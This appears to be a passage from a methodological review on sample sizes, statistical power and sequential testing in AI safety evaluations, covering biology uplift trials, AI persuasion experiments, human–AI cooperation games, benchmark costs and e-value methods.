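The two Anthropic trials with known sample sizes are very small. A comparison of average scores needs a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations to reach 80% power with ten people per condition, and about 1.5 with eight. For the three trials from Anthropic's system cards, Vaccaro and colleagues could give only ratios, not sample sizes, so readers can't calculate how large an effect those trials could have detected.

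The ratios suggest considerable noise. The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a significant ratio of 2.1 for drafting acquisition plans, presumably for that model. Three months later, the Claude 4 card reported a ratio of 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of task, and the gain was no longer significant. The participants or the scoring may have changed, but significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate the effect. The results for Opus 4 (2.5, significant) and Sonnet 4 (1.7, not significant) do not show that Opus 4 gives more help, because that would require a direct comparison of the two, with an interval around the difference.

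### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, whose size the researchers planned in advance. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone (76) or with the internet and leading AI models (77). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. The researchers pre-registered the trial, and staff assessed the work without knowing which group it came from.

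Based on pilot simulations, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Detecting that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 75 people per group. The plan was therefore based on their estimate of the baseline and the uplift they expected, which was a little over twofold. They did not specify the smallest uplift that would have concerned a developer or a regulator.

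The assumed baseline was far too high. Only 5 of the 76 people in the internet group completed the sequence (6.6%), compared with 4 of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered. They calculate that at the observed baseline it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a success rate of about 12% in the AI group) and 73% power to detect a tripling (about 17%).

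In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%. A plan based on their predictions would have needed about 115 people per group and would still have assumed too high a baseline. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline, or longer trials that give more participants time to finish.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at each task separately. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a multilevel model to all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

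This estimate uses more of the data, but it depends on the five tasks being similar enough to represent others. It also doesn't measure the uplift for a whole project. If a project had three independent steps and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. For the three core tasks in the trial, the model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The models of mid-2025 most plausibly gave a modest benefit, but no benefit and a doubling are both still possible.

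### Large enough for one concern and too small for another

The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on the uplift it must detect to inform a safety decision. The table shows sample sizes from the standard formula, assuming a baseline of 6.6% and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Uplift | Success rate with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
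| Twofold | 13.2% | 318 | 526 |
| Threefold | 19.8% | 100 | 165 |
| Fivefold | 33.0% | 32 | 53 |

With about 76 people per group, the trial had 80% power only if the true success rate in the AI group was at least about 22%, more than a threefold uplift. It was therefore larger than needed to detect the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example threshold, but it had only about a quarter of the people needed to detect a doubling with 80% power. A one-sided test like the one Hong and colleagues used would reduce the sample sizes needed for 80% power by about a fifth. Fisher's exact test, which suits such rare successes better, would increase them somewhat.

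The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio is 2.62, so the data rule out a fivefold uplift on the core sequence but not a doubling. If the limit had been set in advance at fivefold, researchers could have reported that the models stayed below it under the conditions of the trial, but they could not have done so for a twofold limit. Ruling out a doubling also takes more participants than detecting one with the same one-sided test. If AI truly made no difference, a trial would need roughly 370 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

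The required sample size depends heavily on the baseline success rate. If 18.8% of the internet group had succeeded, as the plan assumed, about 86 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling with 80% power. If only 1% of people could do the task without AI, detecting a fivefold uplift with 95% power would take about 470 people per group, almost nine times as many as with a 6.6% baseline. The hardest tasks are often the most worrying, and they need the most participants if the only outcome measured is success or failure.

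Measuring partial progress can reduce the required sample. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These 21 results aren't independent of each other, and the same is true of the steps in AISI's simulated attack. Partial progress also matters for safety only if it makes eventual success more likely, so a planner who uses it has to say in advance how much extra progress would be a concern.

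### Persuasion, where participants are cheaper

Researchers who study persuasion can recruit thousands of people because each trial takes minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four pre-registered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, and the whole project took around 4,000 hours of conversation. By comparison, Hong and colleagues' 153 participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

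Hackenburg and colleagues state that they used no statistical test to set their sample size. As pre-registered, they recruited as many people as the participant pool, schedule and budget allowed, and aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader. They didn't derive this rule from an effect size, and it doesn't define how large a persuasive advantage would be a safety concern.

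The sample was nevertheless large enough to give precise answers, as the table shows. All differences are in points on a 100-point agreement scale.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI minus ordinary people | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| AI minus top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| AI minus elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| AI minus professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
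| AI minus coached elite debaters | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Elite debaters after coaching minus before | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| AI held to human speed and length minus coached debaters | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |

Intervals of this width correspond to a minimum detectable effect of a little over 2 points at 80% power. A regulator concerned about an advantage of 3 points could therefore use the results, even though nobody planned the experiments to detect an effect of that size.

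The 19 canvassers held 975 conversations between them, so treating these conversations as independent could overstate the precision. If some canvassers were much more persuasive than others, the effective sample size would be closer to 19. Hackenburg and colleagues allow for this with a multilevel model, and in the first two experiments they estimate a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between persuaders of the same type. If canvassers vary as little, the variation between the 19 of them adds a standard error of only about 0.2 points. More canvassers would still help to check whether the result holds at other firms.

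The last row of the table shows how much more informative a null result can be in a large study. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the interval excludes a difference of more than 1.7 points in either direction. That would pass an equivalence test with bounds of 2 points, although the researchers didn't set such bounds. The effect of coaching is less clear. It didn't close the gap with the AI, but it may have improved the debaters by up to 2.5 points.

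Even this study has a result that depends on a small group. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, so Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The 14.7 pence difference between the two is well measured, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. But only 341 people had the control conversation, so the canvassers' own effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference is held at 14.7 pence, the ratio could lie between about 2.3 and 11. Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio is just as sensitive to an imprecise denominator, so a trial that reports it needs enough people in the group without AI.

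The researchers contacted participants again months later, in a follow-up they hadn't pre-registered. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was down to 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. An evaluator concerned with lasting changes in opinion would therefore have to plan for effects of 1 or 2 points, and also allow for participants who don't return. A sample that easily detects the immediate effect may be too small.

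### When the pilot effect is close to zero

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, pre-registered a power analysis that they then couldn't use. They tested whether people cooperate less when they believe that one member of their group is an AI. In each round of a game, three people and a computer-controlled player received 100 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The two main conditions differed only in whether the computer-controlled player was labelled "human" or "AI".

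Mutzner and colleagues planned to calculate their sample size from the effect size in a pilot, but the pilot effects were close to zero, which made the required sample unrealistically large. If the pilot had shown a difference of half a token, for example, detecting it would have taken about 27,000 people per condition given the variation in this experiment, and hardly anyone would care about a difference that small. They instead aimed for a sample that could detect "substantively meaningful" changes and ended with 236 participants.

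The researchers could have planned their sample size around the smallest effect that would matter. After the study, they set this at a difference of 5 tokens, or about 0.24 standard deviations of a participant's average contribution. Detecting this difference with 80% power in a simple comparison of averages requires about 270 people per condition. If the label has no effect, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 tokens requires about 300 per condition. The study had 114 people in one condition and 122 in the other.

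Their equivalence test passed anyway. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% interval from 3.75 tokens less in the AI condition to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues report that they hadn't pre-registered the test or its bounds. It would also have passed with bounds of 4 tokens but not with bounds of 3, so readers have to decide whether a difference of 4 or 5 tokens is small. Five tokens is 5% of what a player could contribute in a round, but about 12% of the typical contribution of 41 tokens.

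The interval is probably also too narrow, because the model adjusts for each player's contribution in the previous round. The label may already have influenced that contribution, so the adjustment leaves out part of any lasting effect. In the model, an estimated 28% of a change in a player's contribution carries over to the next round. A lasting effect would then be about 1.4 times the estimated one, and the lower end of the interval would move from −3.75 to about −5.2 tokens, just outside the bounds.

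The players also reacted to their group's total, so contributions within a group are correlated. The main model treats each person as a separate unit and has no term for the group. With three people per group and a correlation of 0.1 between their average contributions, the design effect would be 1.2, and 236 people would provide about as much information as 197 independent ones. Sample-size calculations for similar studies should therefore count groups as well as people.

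## Why evaluators rarely plan sample sizes

Calculating a sample size takes minutes, so effort can't explain why evaluators seldom publish one. Nobody appears to have asked them why. Researchers have documented conditions that make planning harder, including vague thresholds, rising costs and a shortage of tasks, but the claim that these conditions cause the lack of planning is an inference. Two other suspected causes, changes of method during a test and weak incentives, are mostly conjecture.

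### Vague thresholds and unknown baselines

To plan a sample size, evaluators must decide how large an effect would be concerning, but AI companies have often described that effect only in words. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 referred to models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Later versions may be more specific, but neither phrase specifies an amount of help. At the 6.6% baseline success rate from the laboratory trial with novices, a study needs about 1,090 people per group to detect a 1.5-fold rise in success with 80% power, but only 32 per group to detect a fivefold rise.

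Luettgau and colleagues describe the same policies differently, as setting exact values at which a model becomes dangerous. Both descriptions could be right if evaluators turn a vague policy into a pass mark on a particular test. But to choose a sample size, the planner also needs to know how far above the mark a model must be before failing to detect it would matter. In their hypothetical example, a model causes concern once it answers 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Distinguishing a true score of 30% from 25% takes about 610 questions, while distinguishing 25.1% from 24.9% takes about 370,000.

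Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit thresholds, such as an uplift ratio that triggers a mandatory review. Until regulators do, an evaluator can calculate the sample size needed to detect each of several effect sizes and ask whoever decides on the release to choose one.

The baseline harm rate is also hard to estimate because a new model has no track record. Kaur notes that published harm rates for leading models are sparse, so she had to assume the rates in her audit. Detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 550 prompts per model if the assumed baseline is 8%, 4,670 if it is 1% and 15,700 if it is 0.3%. A developer can narrow this range with its previous model's results on each prompt, which outsiders usually don't have. Those results also show how much scores vary between prompts.

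### Fixed benchmarks and expensive runs

An evaluator who uses an existing benchmark inherits its size. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that builders often keep benchmarks small to make them cheap to run, even when they could generate more items automatically. They studied six benchmarks, with 14,400 items in total, for models that read images and text. Going from 8,000 items to 14,400 narrowed the 95% confidence interval for a model's overall score from 2.9 points to 2.7, whereas the inverse-square rule predicts about 2.2.

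The overall score gives every benchmark equal weight, so the small benchmarks with the most variable scores contribute most of the error, and adding items to the large ones barely reduces it. Arviv and colleagues therefore advise builders to enlarge the small, variable benchmarks first. That is expensive when experts have to write the items, and METR's small set of long software tasks shows how badly a shortage can limit a test. But evaluators who are short of items can still state how small a difference the existing ones can detect.

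Cost is the best documented obstacle. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. On three benchmarks covering science, mathematics and software, the cost of running the best model at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. These estimates are rough because each is based on only five to seven record-setting models. If the cost per item triples and the budget stays the same, an evaluator can run only a third as many items, and the minimum detectable effect grows by a factor of about 1.7, or 4.2 if the cost rises 18-fold.

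Over the same period, the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Testing a model with last year's abilities is therefore getting cheaper, but a safety evaluator usually has to test the newest model, which tends to be larger and to produce much more text as it reasons.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported that an average task in its main index cost $3.26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both at their highest reasoning effort. At those prices, the 432 prompts needed to detect a fall from 10% to 5% would cost about $1,400 or $3,300 per model, and 4,670 prompts would cost about $15,000 or $36,000. A leading developer can afford either test, but a university group may struggle to afford the larger one. Running GPT-6 Astra at low effort cuts the cost to $0.82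 per task, so the same budget covers four times as many tasks and halves the minimum detectable effect, but the test may miss abilities that appear only at high effort.

Long interactive tasks cost far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one run through a set of unfamiliar puzzle games costs $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. Each attempt at AISI's simulated network attack could use 100 million tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, that many input tokens cost $100 if the model reads them all from a cache and $1,000 if all are new. The 40 attempts needed for a reliable comparison would cost $4,000 to $40,000 per model, excluding output tokens.

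These prices can justify a small sample, but they don't justify omitting the minimum detectable effect, which costs nothing to calculate. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish what their tests cost. Readers could then judge whether an evaluator could have afforded a larger sample.

### Release schedules, secrecy and changing methods

Trials with human participants are limited by time as well as money. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that leading models advance from week to week, while a large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse. The developer may have replaced the tested model by the time the trial ends.

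They suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression fitted to earlier trials:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight the regression gives that benchmark. Evaluators would then save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. The idea is sensible, but the data needed to fit the regression don't yet exist. The nine trials in the review supply only nine uplift ratios, from different tasks, and several are very imprecise. A regression on a handful of benchmarks could fit nine numbers closely and still predict the next trial badly.

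The need for secrecy is another obstacle, because a public plan for a biological uplift trial could teach readers how to do something dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart run a closed pre-registration track. Evaluators would deposit their plans in a restricted repository, and independent reviewers would check the methods before data collection began. Auditors could later compare the report with the plan.

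The proposal doesn't specify who would review the plans, how fast, or what the public would see. A slow review would be useless to a developer about to release a model. There is good reason to keep prompts and protocols secret, but the registry could reasonably publish the number of participants, the effect of concern and the power immediately, since these are rarely dangerous to know. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the group sizes in its 2024 trial of biological research tasks.

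Evaluators may also improve their elicitation, the methods they use to get a model to show what it can do, while a test is under way. These methods can change the result substantially. ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with a standard scaffold that let the model carry its own notes forward, and 99.9% with one that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. No one has documented how often safety evaluators switch methods during a test.

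When evaluators switch methods partway through a test, the trials before and after the change measure different things. Suppose a red team sees no failures in 300 prompts, which would normally put a 95% upper bound of 1.0% on the harm rate. If the team switched to a much stronger attack halfway through, only the last 150 prompts tested that attack, and its upper bound is 2.0%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by developing their method on one set of prompts, then counting failures on a fresh set without changing the method again.

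### Weak incentives

Reviewers and regulators have given evaluators little reason to plan sample sizes. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers accepted at leading conferences and found that 84% compared results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Government guidance on benchmark testing is voluntary and sets no target for power. Kaur also sees a lack of standards across the field. Evaluators can therefore omit a sample-size plan without penalty, though this doesn't show that they would write one if asked.

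Developers may also have a reason to avoid calculating statistical power. "We observed no harmful answers" sounds more reassuring without an admission that the test would probably have missed a doubling of the harm rate. There is no evidence that developers omit power calculations for this reason.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that funders make pre-registration a condition of their grants. Conferences could require one line stating the minimum detectable effect. Kaur argues that independent evaluation is also necessary, because better methods cannot remove a developer's conflict of interest.

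### Sequential tests

A fixed sample size is hard to choose when the baseline, true effect and final budget are uncertain. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether models understand financial charts, notes that evaluators who pay per query routinely stop early because the money runs out, the provider withdraws the model or the interim results look clear. Sequential tests let an evaluator check the data repeatedly and stop early without raising the false-positive rate.

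Ordinary significance tests do not allow testers to keep adding data until the result is significant, because each repeated test is another chance of a false positive. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 10% of prompts. A tester sends each model 100 prompts, runs a standard test at the 5% level, and stops if the difference is significant. If not, the tester adds another 100 prompts per model and tests all the data again, up to 500 per model. The chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist is then about 14% instead of 5%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and with twenty about 25%.

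Arviv and colleagues apply a remedy from clinical trials called group sequential testing. The evaluator fixes the maximum number of looks in advance and computes the usual statistic at look k from all N_k items so far:

Z_k = (S_A − S_B) / √(σ² / N_k)

S_A and S_B are the two models' scores, and σ² is the estimated variance. The version they use, devised by the statistician Stuart Pocock, has the same cut-off at every look at the data, set high enough to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For five looks, the cut-off is 2.41 instead of 1.96, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.016.

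This design uses up to five batches of 107 prompts, or 535 per model, to detect the fall from 10% to 5% that needed 432 per model. On average, the test stops after about 350 prompts if the fall is real and about 520 if the models don't differ. The design therefore saves money when the effect is real but costs more when it isn't, unless the evaluator adds a rule for stopping tests that are unlikely to find a difference.

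Early stopping also exaggerates the estimated effect. In this example, the tester can stop at the first look only if the observed fall is at least about 8.7 points, although the true fall is 5. The tester should therefore report when the test stopped and correct the estimate for early stopping.

Arviv and colleagues replayed past results for 1,000 pairs of models that read images and text. When the models were more than 2 points apart, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the items. It separated 76% of all pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. This comparison favors the sequential test because it could use all 14,400 items when a pair was close. Their method assumes independent items, and they did not correct for comparing many pairs.

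Newer methods rely on e-values and don't require the evaluator to fix the number of looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. The bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth and can't go into debt. If the game is fair, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. An evaluator who rejects the null when wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they look.

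Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model's harm rate is 1% or more. A bettor who expects a rate of 0.1% can multiply their wealth by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) after each safe answer and by 0.001/0.01 (0.1) after each harmful one. On average, the bettor breaks even if the true rate is exactly 1% and loses money if it is higher.

With no harmful answers, wealth reaches 20 after 332 prompts, while the fixed test that allows no failures needs 299. One harmful answer raises the requirement to 587 prompts but doesn't end the test. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes after about 445 prompts on average. The guarantee covers only independent prompts and one unchanged model, so it doesn't hold if a developer patches the model and restarts the test.

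*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting to decide whether an update made a model better, worse or no different within a tolerance δ. An AI judge first predicts how the two versions compare on every prompt, and people then label one prompt at a time. Each labelled prompt scores +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. Four bettors test whether the average score lies above or below +δ and −δ. Each must reach a wealth of 40 instead of 20, because two of the null hypotheses are true at once and a wrong decision requires rejecting at least one of them.

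In their simulations and on two question-answering datasets, the method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. One common alternative, which concentrates on prompts where the judge is unsure, needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Because it rarely checks prompts where the judge is confident, a single confident error would carry so much weight that the bettor has to keep every stake small.

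*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same idea to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true accuracy, however many questions the evaluator asks. Each interval is made up of the candidate accuracies against which a bettor has not yet reached a wealth of 20. In the paper's preliminary experiments, choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than using predictions to pick the most informative ones.

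Evaluators using sequential methods still need the right trial unit. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* uses whole episodes as the units for betting because results within an episode are correlated. The applications by Arviv, Zhou, Hsu and their respective colleagues also concern accuracy rather than harm, although Li and colleagues' bound on unseen types of failure offers a similar guarantee for safety testing. With all of these methods, evaluators must still choose the effect of concern. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the developer has to set the tolerance, δ, and if it is wide enough, a harmful change counts as no change.

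### When a power calculation is the wrong tool

Some red-teamers are looking for one example of a dangerous behaviour. If they find one and can reproduce it, they have shown that the model is capable of the behaviour, and a power calculation would not strengthen the proof. Exploratory red-teamers therefore don't need to plan a sample size, as long as they report only what they found. This reasoning no longer applies once a developer cites the same exercise as evidence that the model is safe, or safer than another.

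Another objection is that power is a concept from significance testing, while many evaluators only want to estimate how well a model performs. Luettgau and colleagues argue that comparing a single score with a threshold is unreliable near the threshold, and that evaluators should estimate the probability that the model has crossed it. Their threshold is 25%. If every possible score is equally likely before the test and a model then answers 6 of 20 questions correctly, the probability that its true score exceeds 25% is about 74%. If it answers 60 of 200 correctly, the probability is about 95%. The observed score is 30% in both cases, but only the larger test would justify a confident decision.

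When the goal is estimation, evaluators therefore need to calculate precision instead of power. For a score near 25%, a 95% interval of 5 points either way takes about 290 questions, and one of 3 points takes about 800. The objection is valid for descriptive benchmark reports, which don't need to state power if they give an interval. Evaluators running a release test still need to decide in advance how narrow the interval has to be.

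The most serious objection is that planners often invent the inputs. A reported "80% power" may rest on a guessed baseline, a guessed correlation and an effect chosen to suit the budget. Even Hong and colleagues, who based their plan on pilot simulations, assumed almost three times the success rate they observed in the internet group.

This is a good reason not to demand a single power figure from the first study of a new behaviour. Such a study can instead report how its minimum detectable effect changes across plausible baselines. Rough inputs are enough for some planning decisions. In a two-sided test with separate prompts, AdvBench's 520 prompts are too few to detect a halving with 80% power whether the baseline is 8%, 1% or 0.3%, so a planner can tell that the comparison needs more prompts without knowing which baseline is right. The objection is weakest for a developer that repeats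 the same test on each new model, because its earlier results supply most of the inputs.
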